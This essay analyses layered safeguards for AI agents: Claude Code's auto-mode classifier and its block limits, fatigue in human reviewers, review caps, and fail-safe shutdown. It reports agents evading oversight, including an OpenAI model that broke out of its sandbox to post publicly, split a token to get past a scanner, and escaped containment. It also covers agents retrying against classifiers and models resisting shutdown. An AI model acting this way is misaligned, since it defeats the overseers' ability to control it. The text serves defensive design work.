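If a strict safeguard blocks 90% of dangerous actions but people switch it off in 25% of sessions, it blocks 67.5% overall. A milder one that blocks 80% and stays on in 90% of sessions blocks 72%. These totals assume that dangerous actions are equally common in sessions with the safeguard on and sessions with it off. If people switch the safeguard off for their longest and most ambitious tasks, as seems likely, the strict safeguard does even worse.

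The pressure to remove prompts extends beyond the ordinary ones. Bypass mode still shows a confirmation prompt when it detects a command that would delete something like the user's home directory. Recent versions let users turn that off too, with the setting CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS. Anthropic warns users to set it only where losing everything would be acceptable. An organisation can forbid bypass mode, but its developers will find the prompts just as annoying and may respond by writing broader permission rules.

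Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt at a safeguard that people will leave on. The payroll software company Gusto adopted it because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. Auto mode's classifier has issued at least one denial in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026. This evidence is weak because it comes from a customer story in Anthropic's own announcement, but it suggests that engineers will tolerate a safeguard that occasionally stops them.

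### How auto mode gives way

Anthropic's November 2026 documentation sets different rules for outages, repeated blocks and work done by helper agents. When the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. This does limited harm because the agent can still read files and edit the project while it waits. The denial is also easy to undo, since the agent can try again when the classifier recovers.

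In many sessions Anthropic's servers now check the agent's actions, and this layer fails in stages. If the servers return no verdict, Claude Code sometimes waits before denying the action, to delay the agent's next attempt. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it ends the agent's turn with a warning. According to Anthropic, earlier versions denied each action immediately and never ended the turn, so an agent could have kept sending requests to a service that was down.

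Claude Code used to show a red error when a single check failed. It now shows a dim notice that the check had no usable answer. That seems reasonable for a fault that often clears within seconds, provided a long outage still produces a clear warning.

Anthropic has also made it easier to tell a failed check from a real block. Sometimes a separate safety filter stops the classifier from reading a conversation because of something said earlier in it. Claude Code still denies the agent's action, but it now tells the agent that the action has not been judged unsafe. Earlier versions returned the same message as a real block and counted the denial towards the limit on repeated blocks, so an agent could reach that limit even if the classifier had not judged any action unsafe.

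When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and looks for a safer way to do the job. A false alarm therefore leads to one retry instead of ending the session. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. Users can't change these limits, but auto mode resumes if they approve the action.

At the false alarm rate of 0.4% that Anthropic reported in March, three unrelated false alarms in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries, so three blocks in a row almost certainly have a common cause. The cause could be an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, but according to Anthropic it is usually a classifier that lacks information about the user's own infrastructure, which a person can supply. The limit of 20 blocks catches an agent that mixes blocked actions with permitted ones,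 though at the same rate a session would reach it through false alarms alone after about 5,000 checked actions.

The classifier checks a helper agent's task before it starts, each risky action while it works, and the whole job at the end. The final review fails open, so if it can't take place, the helper's report still goes through with a note attached. The earlier checks limit the harm, because the system would already have denied any risky action that didn't get a verdict. The remaining danger is that the report may contain hostile instructions the helper picked up from a web page.

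The note is a weak signal because it goes to the agent that started the helper, not to a person. In the failed runs Wang and colleagues studied, agents seldom acted on evidence of an error even when it was in their own record. Showing the note to the user as well would better meet the second criterion.

During an unattended run, Claude Code has no user to ask. In the March 2026 design, it ended the process when a run reached either limit on blocks. Under the current rules, it denies the action and lets the run continue. The change is better by the fifth criterion, because a developer who finds that three false alarms ended an overnight job at midnight has a good reason to bypass the checks the next night.

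The change has a drawback, because the old limit also stopped an agent from trying one variation after another. Suppose a classifier misses one dangerous action in ten and each variation is an independent attempt. An agent limited to three attempts gets at least one past the classifier 27% of the time, and an agent allowed 20 does so 88% of the time. These figures are too high, because real variations resemble each other and the classifier would probably block many of them for the same reason. An agent that can keep trying all night still has a better chance than one limited to three attempts.

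An unattended run still stops with an error if Anthropic's servers fail to return a verdict ten times in a row. Ten blocks in a row don't stop it, although they are better evidence that something is wrong with the agent. Reducing the agent's permissions might work better than stopping the run or letting it continue unchanged. After the third block, Claude Code could switch the run to dontAsk mode, where the agent would finish what it could with approved tools and report what it had left undone.

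Claude Code already handles its most destructive deletions in a similar way. In a terminal session, the user has two minutes to approve a command that would delete something like the home directory, and if nobody answers, Claude Code denies the command. After three unanswered prompts, it stops asking and denies all such deletions until the user sends a new message. The safeguard therefore fails closed when nobody is there, while the rest of the work continues.

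### Whether a person is a sound fallback

Handing repeated blocks to a person can let harmless sessions continue, but it also risks letting dangerous actions through. The testers in Anthropic's permission prompt study caught about one dangerous command in seven, far fewer than the classifier. The fallback therefore lets a less accurate person overrule the classifier on exactly the actions it has blocked. If 100 sessions reach the limit and 10 are dangerous, a person who catches dangers at the testers' rate would stop one or two of those 10. Denying every action would stop all 10 but leave the other 90 sessions stuck.

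The best reply is that the user and the classifier have different information. When a developer asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the developer knows whether that includes branches on the shared server, but the classifier has to infer it from the transcript. If the developer wants those branches gone and has the right to delete them, approving the deletion isn't an error. The testers didn't have this knowledge because they weren't working on their own projects.

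The prompt is also rare, it follows several blocks, and a single approval returns the work to the classifier, so the user doesn't face a long series of prompts. This should make users more careful than they are with most prompts. But most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so rarity alone isn't enough.

Anthropic accepts that a careful human reviewer may do better than the classifier. In March it conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews each action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The study doesn't contradict this, because it measured how people in general respond to prompts, not how well a careful reviewer could do.

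A person is therefore a reasonable fallback when it is unclear what the user wants, but less so when it is unclear what a command will do, because a user who hasn't read a long script can't tell whether it leaks a password. Similarly, Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

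People are a poor fallback when there are many actions to approve. If the classifier goes down, Claude Code doesn't turn every denied action into a prompt, and a user who wants to approve the actions has to switch modes. But if a conversation is too long for the classifier, Claude Code falls back on permission prompts. The testers did worst in long sessions, so it would be safer to deny the actions until somebody shortens the conversation.

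Claude Code also has a form of approval that demands more than a click. After a block, the user can write a message allowing the action, but it must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't clear the block, but a message that also names the branch can. The approval normally covers only that one action. Typing the branch name makes the user at least look at it. Anthropic could measure how much this helps by repeating its study with half the testers typing their approvals.

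## Sizing the other layers for what the first one passes on

A structural engineer sizes a column for the largest force that the yielding beams can deliver, rather than for everyday loads. The designer of a safeguard stack can do the same calculation with numbers of cases instead of forces. Once the fuse element fails, the layer behind it must handle every case the fuse element no longer settles, which can be many times its usual load.

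Claude Code's classifier, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, is a good worked example because it has two stages with published error rates. Stage 1 gives a yes-or-no answer for each action without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Stage 2 receives the same input but reasons before it decides. It runs only on the actions that stage 1 flags, which saves the compute needed to reason about the rest.

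| | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages together | 0.4% | 17% |

Stage 2 clears most of stage 1's false alarms. It also releases some dangerous actions that stage 1 had caught, so the miss rate goes up.

### When stage 2 fails

Suppose 10,000 actions reach the classifier and 20 of them are dangerous (an invented share). Normally the two stages block about 40 harmless actions and miss 3.4 dangerous ones. Now suppose stage 2 stops answering while stage 1 keeps working, perhaps because the slower reasoning step times out. Something else has to settle stage 1's flags:

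flags = harmless actions × false alarm rate + dangerous actions × (1 − miss rate)

flags = 9,980 × 0.085 + 20 × 0.934 = 848 + 19 = 867

| What happens to the 867 flagged actions | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 decides, as normal | 40 | 3.4 |
| A person decides, and catches 5% of the dangerous ones | Few | 19 |
| The system refuses them all | 848 | 1.3 |
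| The system runs them all | 0 | 20 |

The 5% is the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. With a person as the fallback, the stack does hardly better than one with no classifier. Even if the person blocked 17%, as testers did early in a session, about 17 of the 20 dangerous actions would run. To match stage 2, the person would have to catch 89% of the flagged dangerous actions.

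A designer who looked only at normal traffic would underestimate how many cases a human reviewer would get when stage 2 fails. If a person reviewed every blocked action, they would get about 57 cases with the full classifier and 867 after stage 2 failed. That is a 15-fold increase, far more than a beam's overstrength. The share of cases that are dangerous would also fall from nearly 30% to about 2%, so a reviewer who approved everything would be right 98% of the time.

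Refusing flagged actions lets fewer dangerous actions run than normal operation does, but it blocks 21 times as much harmless work. This row is closer to what Claude Code does when its classifier returns no verdict. Some of the load may still reach a person. If these refusals counted towards auto mode's limit of 20 blocks, a session would reach that limit from false alarms alone after about 235 checked actions instead of about 5,000.

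Stage 2 needs sizing as well. If stage 1 failed and every action went to stage 2, its load would rise from 867 actions to 10,000. An outage of the model service would probably stop both stages. If the system then asked a person about every action, reviewing 10,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours.

### How far to trust these figures

The false alarm rates come from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, but the miss rates come from only 52 real dangerous actions. With so few cases, the full classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and stage 1's from about 2% to 17%. It is more certain that stage 2 raises the miss rate than by how much, because stage 2 can release actions that stage 1 caught but can't catch actions that stage 1 let through. The miss rate also rose on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

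The figure of 19 dangerous actions is an illustration rather than a forecast. The 5% comes from a different study with different dangerous commands, and a person may read a flagged action more carefully than those testers read routine prompts. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since March.

The estimate of 867 flags is more robust because it depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. If 2 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous instead of 20, stage 1 would still raise about 852 flags. A designer who has measured the false alarm rate can therefore size the next layer without knowing how common dangerous actions are.

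Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for that measurement. Wang and colleagues cite a study of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

### A reviewer who wears out

Sending every flag to a person looks cautious, but it can let more danger through than sending fewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of how this could happen. Software scores each proposed action for risk. Actions that score at or above a threshold go to a reviewer, and the rest run. The reviewer's reliability depends on how many actions they have already handled:

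r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

Here r(l) is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at review number l, and C is the number of reviews they can do before tiring. Turan set the slope to 0.02 and the minimum, r_min, to 0.2. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A low threshold leaves little danger among the actions that run unchecked, but it also fills the reviewer's queue, so more of the dangerous actions arrive when the reviewer is tired. Turan tried every threshold on 125 actions and recorded the share of danger that got through:

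| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The formula gives a rough check on these numbers. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the 125, a reviewer with C = 25 who saw all 125 would miss about 52% of them. Turan's 57% is a little higher, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late.

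This is a simulation with no human reviewers. It assumes that reviewers get steadily worse as they tire, so it unsurprisingly finds that overloading them does harm. Turan acknowledges this and proposes fitting the fatigue curve to real people. Turan also labelled the 125 actions alone and chose mostly hard ones, so the percentages don't describe ordinary traffic.

The model assumes that fresh reviewers catch every dangerous action, which is generous. A more realistic reviewer might catch 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that. If this reviewer checked all 867 flags, they would catch about 6% of the dangerous actions. If they checked only the 50 most suspicious flags and let the rest run, they would catch more, as long as those 50 contained at least a third of the dangerous actions. Turan's effect could therefore still hold with weaker reviewers, but the gain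 would be small, because the reviewer would catch only about three of the 19 flagged dangerous actions even if all 19 were among the 50.

Turan's software can only escalate an action or run it. If it could also refuse actions, then under the same assumptions a reviewer with C = 25 could handle 25 of the 125 actions at full reliability while the system refused the other 100, and no dangerous action would get through. But the refused actions would include about 34 of the 42 that Turan labelled safe, and most of the 52 that only needed somebody's approval.

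The number of cases that reach the human reviewer also depends on who writes the escalation rule. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers. The pragmatic one called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. The pragmatic reviewer's rule would therefore escalate 38 actions, and the cautious reviewer's rule would escalate 80. A person who can review 50 actions could handle only the pragmatic reviewer's rule.

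### Adding reviewers

The obvious way to restore the margin is to employ more people. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, uses a standard queueing formula to work out how many:

average wait = chance of having to wait / (reviewers × cases each handles per hour − cases arriving per hour)

Suppose the 867 flags arrive at random over an eight-hour day, about 108 an hour, and a reviewer takes 30 seconds per flag on average. One reviewer can just keep up, with an average wait of 4.7 minutes. A second reviewer cuts the wait to about 8 seconds. But if the same flags arrive within one hour, the team needs eight reviewers to keep up.

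Besanson concludes that a designer must choose the rule for escalating cases and the number of reviewers together. The design compares the expected wait for a reviewer with how long the action stays easy to undo. If the wait is longer, the escalation comes too late to be useful, however good the reviewer is.

This calculation accounts for speed but not attention. Eight people could clear 867 flags in an hour, but each would handle about 108, far beyond the capacities in Turan's model. Keeping everyone to 25 reviews would take 35 people. Some evidence from real work suggests that giving people less time per case lowers the quality of their work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners who had less time for each application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

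Over several years, hiring may also fail to keep pace. Naito defines the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes. If that load grows by a fixed percentage a year while capacity stays level, extra capacity buys only a limited delay:

years gained = ln(factor by which capacity rises) / ln(1 + growth rate)

If the review load grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4. Naito's argument concerns patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work, and the growth rate is illustrative. Unlike a patent office, a company that runs its own coding agents can limit the load by running fewer of them. It still has to choose to do so, because adding agents is much quicker than training people to review their work.

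### Moving the threshold with the load

Another option is to change which cases count as serious enough for a person. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out when this pays. In their model, the system should escalate a case if:

expected harm from deciding automatically ≥ cost of a review + cost of the extra delay to everyone else in the queue

As the backlog grows, each new case delays more people, so the threshold should rise and the system should decide more cases by itself. If the classifier starts making more mistakes, the expected harm goes up and the threshold should fall. These two rules conflict when a classifier fails during a surge. Wang and Rachev's proof that the threshold should fall assumes that the added risk outweighs the added congestion.

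In a simulation of a content moderation service, the classifier switched at random between a good state and a bad one. With a fixed threshold, the severe error rate was 40.85%. A threshold that responded to the backlog cut the rate to 4.65%, and one that also responded to the classifier's state cut it to 2.54%.

The paper probably overstates the gap between fixed and moving thresholds. Under the fixed threshold, the five reviewers had an average of only 0.22 cases in hand between them, so the system was sending them almost nothing. A better fixed threshold would presumably have made more use of them. The paper also puts the team's capacity at 7.5 cases a minute, although five reviewers at the stated 1.2 each would manage 6. And the simulated reviewers never tire or make mistakes, so the simulation leaves out the problem Turan's model addresses.

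A threshold that rises with the backlog makes the system fail open a little at a time. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes the same process in people who check drafts written by AI. As the queue grows, each minute of checking holds up more drafts, so the reviewer needs a stronger sign of trouble before checking one, and more drafts get no review. If the threshold is written into software, somebody can read it and log every change, but the extra cases still go unchecked. In an emergency like the one at the Milford Haven refinery, where the danger produced the alarms, the threshold would rise just when more of the cases mattered.

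Wang and Rachev's own answer is to cap the threshold at the highest risk the organisation will ever accept without a review. Cases above the cap must go to people however large the backlog is, so the team has to be able to handle the average number of these cases over good and bad periods. If it can't, no choice of threshold will help, and the organisation has to add reviewers or turn work away.

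Suppose a team can review six cases a minute. The classifier passes it three cases a minute when working well and twelve during bad spells. Good spells last 20 minutes on average and bad ones 5, so the team receives an average of 4.8 cases a minute and can keep up over time. A team sized for the normal three a minute would never catch up. But even the six-a-minute team builds up a backlog of 30 cases in a typical bad spell and needs ten minutes to clear it, so an average below capacity doesn't guarantee a short wait.

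### Capping the work that comes in

A cap limits the work to what the reviewers can do well. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. Above that maximum, the system has to slow down, pause the less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

Naito suggests setting the cap by plotting each day's workload against the errors found later, and staying below the load at which errors start to rise. Reid and colleagues would also slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. This is the best of their measures for setting the cap because it shows whether the reviewers are still reading.

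A cap on the number of cases may not fully limit the reviewers' workload. When the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the breadth of their protection. An agent allowed 50 actions an hour might likewise put the same work into a few long scripts that each take much longer to review. Naito therefore caps the time reviewers spend. That protects the reviewers even if nobody can predict how long a case will take, but it doesn't shorten the queue. If work keeps arriving faster than they can finish it, the backlog keeps growing, so the system must also limit what it accepts.

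A cap means that some people lose out, and choosing them is unpleasant. Without a cap, an overload still harms people because reviews become a formality. If a stack's classifier might fail, a cap is the best of these remedies because it takes effect at once and doesn't rely on tired people staying alert. Extra reviewers help with slow, foreseeable growth. A moving threshold helps decide which cases get the limited places, as long as the system refuses or delays the others.

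### No natural upper bound

A beam's overstrength determines the maximum load engineers must design the column to carry. A failed classifier has no such limit and may pass on every action it receives. The number of actions can also rise during the failure, because agents retry after a refusal. The harm from a single action varies too, since one missed command might delete a temporary file or a company's main database.

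The designer has to build the ceiling, and one kind limits how long a case can wait. In Besanson's example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more goes to a manager, and if no manager answers within ten minutes, the system denies the order. Besanson requires this default because otherwise orders would go through without review whenever the managers were busy.

The review queue can also be capped. Suppose the reviewer behind the failed stage 2 takes only 50 of the 867 flagged actions and the system refuses the other 817. If the 50 are chosen at random, about one is dangerous, and the reviewer will probably approve it. Including stage 1's misses, about 2.2 dangerous actions run, fewer than the usual 3.4, and the reviewer releases up to 49 harmless ones. However much the traffic grows, the reviewer can't approve more than 50 dangerous actions.

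The cap also changes which cases the reviewer should see. If unreviewed actions run by default, the reviewer should get the most suspicious ones. If the system refuses unreviewed actions, the reviewer can only release actions, so it is safer to send them the flags that look most like false alarms. A designer who switches the default from running to refusing without reversing the queue order would send the worst cases to a reviewer who approves nearly everything.

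A limited queue does not affect dangerous actions that stage 1 fails to flag. Those require a limit on the action itself, such as allowing an account to delete at most ten branches an hour. Besanson ranks the places to put such a limit, from weakest to strongest: an instruction in the agent's prompt, code in the software that directs the agent, a tool that blocks the action, and a control outside the agent's process, such as account permissions. The agent may find a way around a limit in the software that directs it.

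In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, no order broke a hard limit as long as the rules were exact and the checks worked. When Besanson made the rules and checks less reliable, the number of violations appeared to depend on those errors, not on the number of chances to break a rule. Although the simulation is artificial, it shows the behavior a designer wants from a hard limit. The limit of ten branches would still hold even if the agents tried to delete a thousand in a day, but a developer with eleven old branches to remove would have to wait an hour to remove the last one.

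## Stopping the system as the last resort

Shutdown should be the last safeguard to fail, just as the foundations of a building designed for earthquakes should still be sound after the beams have yielded. Somebody must still be able to stop the agent even if the classifier is overloaded, the monitor has missed something and the reviewers have stopped reading.

Shutdown is a harmless way to fail if the system has a safe state, a condition people can leave it in without causing harm. A coding agent that only reads files is always in a safe state, but a car on a motorway reaches one only after it has slowed down and left the traffic.

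### Fail-safe and fault-tolerant design

When a part breaks, a fail-safe system stops its normal work and moves to a safe state, while a fault-tolerant system keeps working. The Large Hadron Collider needs both designs because its proton beams carry enough energy to damage the machine.

The collider as a whole is fail-safe. *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016) describes signal loops that carry permission for the beams to circulate. About 4,000 monitors detect stray particles, and other equipment reports its own faults. When any of these detects a problem, the permission disappears and magnets steer the beams out of the ring within about 270 microseconds, or three laps. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a break in the permission signal is designed to have the same effect. If the protection system has a fault, the physicists therefore lose some running time,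 but the beams aren't left unprotected.

The equipment that removes the beams has to be fault-tolerant, because its own failure could wreck the machine. Fifteen magnets kick each beam out of the ring, and *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (2016) treats a dump as safe if at least 14 of them fire. Suppose each magnet failed once in 1,000 attempts, independently of the others. A dump that needed all 15 would fail about once in 67 attempts, but one that needed only 14 would fail about once in 9,600. Sensors also check the dump system's electricity, cooling and vacuum. If these start to deteriorate, the system dumps the beam while it can still do so cleanly.

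An AI agent can likewise be fail-safe only if the mechanism that stops it is fault-tolerant. One way to copy the collider's permission signal is to give the agent login credentials that expire every few minutes unless a separate service renews them. If the operator loses contact with the agent, the agent's access ends automatically. But a fault in the renewal service would stop every agent, including those doing useful work. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* calls such needless stops spurious failures and warns that too many of them can obscure real faults.

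Shutdown also has to be fast enough. The study breaks the response into steps, which for an AI system would be roughly:

response time = detection + decision + signalling + action + time to reach the safe state

An agent copying 100 gigabytes of customer data to an outside server at 100 megabytes a second will finish in about 17 minutes. If a monitor takes 15 minutes to raise an alert, most of the data has already gone and only about two minutes remain to stop the agent. An agent that deletes a database may need only seconds. Some faults at the collider also develop too fast for any response, so engineers place absorbers where the stray beam would hit. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the hourly limit on deletions described earlier, which doesn't depend on detection.

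### Robots and half-finished migrations

Stopping a robot may be unsafe, depending on where it is. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) considers a hospital delivery robot whose route a language model plans. Software outside the model checks each action against a mission that an operator has digitally signed, and a second check covers physical safety. In 240 trials, attackers' messages led the models to depart from the mission 109 times, and the first check rejected all 109 resulting actions. However, the trials didn't run the actions on a robot, so they leave open what a moving robot should do after a rejection if, for example, it is blocking a fire door or holding a tray above a patient.

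Chepuri and Srivastava include an emergency controller among the trusted parts that the language model can't change. A designer could give this controller a few pre-approved actions, such as braking, lowering the load and moving to the side of the corridor. The list should be short, because anyone who can trigger an emergency can set off these actions without the usual approval. Attackers may also want the robot to stop. One attack in the paper uses false emergency messages to make it stop or wait, which could keep medicine from reaching a ward. Staff need a physical stop button, but a printed notice in front of the robot's camera shouldn't be able to trigger a stop.

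Software can have the same problem. Suppose an agent is moving two million customer records to a new database, and somebody stops it after 1.2 million. If the application already uses the new database, 800,000 customers appear to have no account. If it still uses the old one, and the agent has been deleting each record after copying it, the 1.2 million customers whose records were moved appear to have no account.

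The designer can avoid this by creating a safe state before the work starts. The agent copies the records but deletes nothing, and the application switches to the new database in a single step at the end. Stopping the agent before the switch wastes some work but loses no data. If the job can't be arranged that way, the agent can work in batches and leave the data consistent after each one. With four-minute batches, an orderly stop takes two minutes on average.

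Waiting two minutes is acceptable when an agent has misunderstood its task, but not when it is leaking passwords, so the operator also needs a way to stop it immediately. A separate program should then undo the unfinished batch, because the agent is under suspicion. The operator also has to find and stop anything the agent started elsewhere, such as a scheduled job on another server, because it may keep running after the session ends.

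### Steering back to safety

A system that can't safely stop may still be able to recover. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReGuard, a guard that predicts trouble and then takes over, whereas most guards only refuse. A monitor judges each proposed action, and a recovery policy chooses a replacement when the monitor rejects one.

The monitor relies on a margin, which measures how far the system is from failure. For a car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The monitor estimates:

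safety value = the smallest margin the system will reach if it does everything it can to stay safe

If the safety value is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A car that needs 40 metres to brake but only 25 to swerve still has a positive value when it is 30 metres from an obstacle, although braking would end in a crash. At 20 metres the value is negative, and no guard can prevent the crash. ReGuard lets an action through if the estimated value afterwards is positive, and otherwise the recovery policy acts.

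Pandya and colleagues trained both parts together by trial and error in simulation, starting from a small language model. In a simple driving simulation with ReGuard choosing every action, 77.3% of trips reached the goal safely and 18.8% failed. For a guard with exact information about the car's surroundings, the figures were 85.2% and 13.2%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, reached the goal in 39.5% of trips, though newer models might do much better.

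The researchers also used ReGuard as a backup for other models and compared it with a guard that could only stop. The stop-only guard had the fewest failures, but the models completed no more trips with it than without a guard, because trips that would have ended in collisions were left unfinished instead. Even that result overstates how well the guard would work in a real car, which can't stop instantly, because the guard could end the simulation just before a crash.

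Adding a recovery policy to the stop-only guard's monitor hardly helped. One of the policies tested had reached the goal in 81.9% of trips when it drove the whole way, but the monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, so the policy usually took over too late. The collider's engineers solved the same problem by dumping the beam while a clean dump was still possible. A designer who buys a monitor and a recovery system from different suppliers should therefore test whether the monitor leaves the recovery system enough time to act.

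In a shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. Refusing to act was not safe, because an over-budget order would then go through. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the small model it was built from. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training, but eight carts are too few to distinguish the models confidently.

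ReGuard can't replace shutdown. Its monitor recognised only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy would fail to save the car. Training also requires a simulator that reliably detects when something has gone wrong. Engineers can build one for cars or shopping carts, but a company's servers and the people who depend on them are much harder to simulate. Recovery is best used before shutdown, to bring the system to a point where stopping it does no harm.

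### A system that might not accept being stopped

Some researchers expect advanced AI to resist shutdown, because being turned off would get in the way of almost any goal it pursued. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In published experiments, some language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, although the settings were artificial and the results depended heavily on the instructions.

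*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes reversing the incentive by making shutdown the AI's main goal. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others, had explored this idea earlier. The AI's second goal is useful work, which it pursues if it can't shut itself down. An AI too weak to reach its off switch therefore does best by working, while one powerful enough to be dangerous can reach the switch and turns itself off.

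The design places the AI inside two nested sandboxes, with the off switch between them. The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability can get out of it. For example, they could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down when anyone visits it, and tell the AI the address. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the internet could then immediately achieve its main goal, which is to be shut down. To detect an ability to manipulate people, the developers could use puzzles about what other people think, provided the puzzles are easier than manipulating a real person.

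The inner sandbox is a fuse element, and it can be too strong in the same way as a beam. An AI that can't break out of it may still be able to talk a user into doing something dangerous. Conitzer sets out four conditions under which developers would never create a dangerous AI. For every dangerous level of ability:

- a lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox
- developers test an AI that has reached the lower level but not the dangerous one, before they try anything stronger
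- that AI escapes and presses the switch immediately
- the developers then stop building stronger AIs

The proof is that a weaker AI would have come before any dangerous one and shut itself down, and the developers would have stopped there. This assumes that developers foresee every dangerous ability and that abilities grow without large jumps. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and uses them mainly to show where the plan could fail.

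The AI would also have to pursue its goals as written. Training that rewards a model for completing every task might lead it to delay its shutdown until it had finished the second goal too. It might shut down in a destructive way, or first create other AIs to make sure it stayed off. Training could also teach a model to look for ways out of a sandbox without giving it a lasting goal of being turned off, which would leave the developers worse off than before.

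People may be the weakest part of the plan, because a company whose AI keeps shutting itself down has an obvious reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer accepts that an immediate restart with a stronger sandbox would make the original safeguard pointless, and suggests restarting only after developers have studied the shutdown and found good reason to proceed. But commercial pressure to restart affects every kind of shutdown, so it is a weak reason to reject the safety valve in particular.

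The proposal's main attraction is that nobody has to notice the danger or decide to act on it. Developers could add it to other safeguards, although Conitzer offers no general proof that this is always harmless. The paper includes no experiments. Because the valve depends on training having given the AI the right goal, developers would be unwise to make it the last layer.

### OpenAI's stops in 2026

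A shutdown also needs an organisation willing to use it. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* disclosed that the company had withdrawn a new model from internal use. The model could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way round them.

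In one case, the instructions for a public programming contest were to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub, but OpenAI had told the model to post them only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its work to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces, rejoined them while its program was running, and openly stated that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

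OpenAI responded to incidents like these by pausing access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

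The account doesn't give the dates or length of the withdrawal, but it does report that limited access had returned several weeks before publication. It also gives no figure for how much the withdrawal set the company back. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the company had taken down a popular system "at expense to internal acceleration", in a message quoted by the blog thezvi. The withdrawal therefore slowed the company's own research, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

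The same blog praised the pause but criticised the restart, because most of the fixes did more to catch the model's attempts than to prevent them. OpenAI could reply that it had also improved the model's training and had seen no serious circumvention since. The criticism is still reasonable, because a shutdown only gives developers time to find the cause.

ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported another stop in August. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported a further one in September, when the security upgrades made after the cyberattack had proved insufficient. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model used a gap in the filtering of internet addresses to contact an outside chatbot on 20 September. The monitoring system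 raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

Nearly nine-tenths of the delay therefore came after a person knew about the problem. A better monitor could have saved 15 minutes at most. OpenAI decided to scrap that model's training run and start over, which is closer to what the blog had called for in July.

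### Keeping shutdown the strongest layer

A shutdown system needs its own computers, network connections and credentials that the agent can't touch. In one low-severity incident in OpenAI's July replay, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. If it had run, and a shutdown program had been among those processes, the agent could have disabled that program by accident. ATLAS, one of the collider's large detectors, has a safety system that can cut the power without the software that normally runs the detector.

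A second way to stop the system adds little if both depend on the same part. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* gives a formula for this:

chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Here c is the chance that a shared cause disables both stops, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each fails for its own reasons. If each fails once in 100 attempts and they share no cause of failure, both fail together once in 10,000. A shared cause that occurs once in 1,000 attempts raises this to about once in 900. An automatic stop and a manual one could easily share such a cause if both use the same login service.

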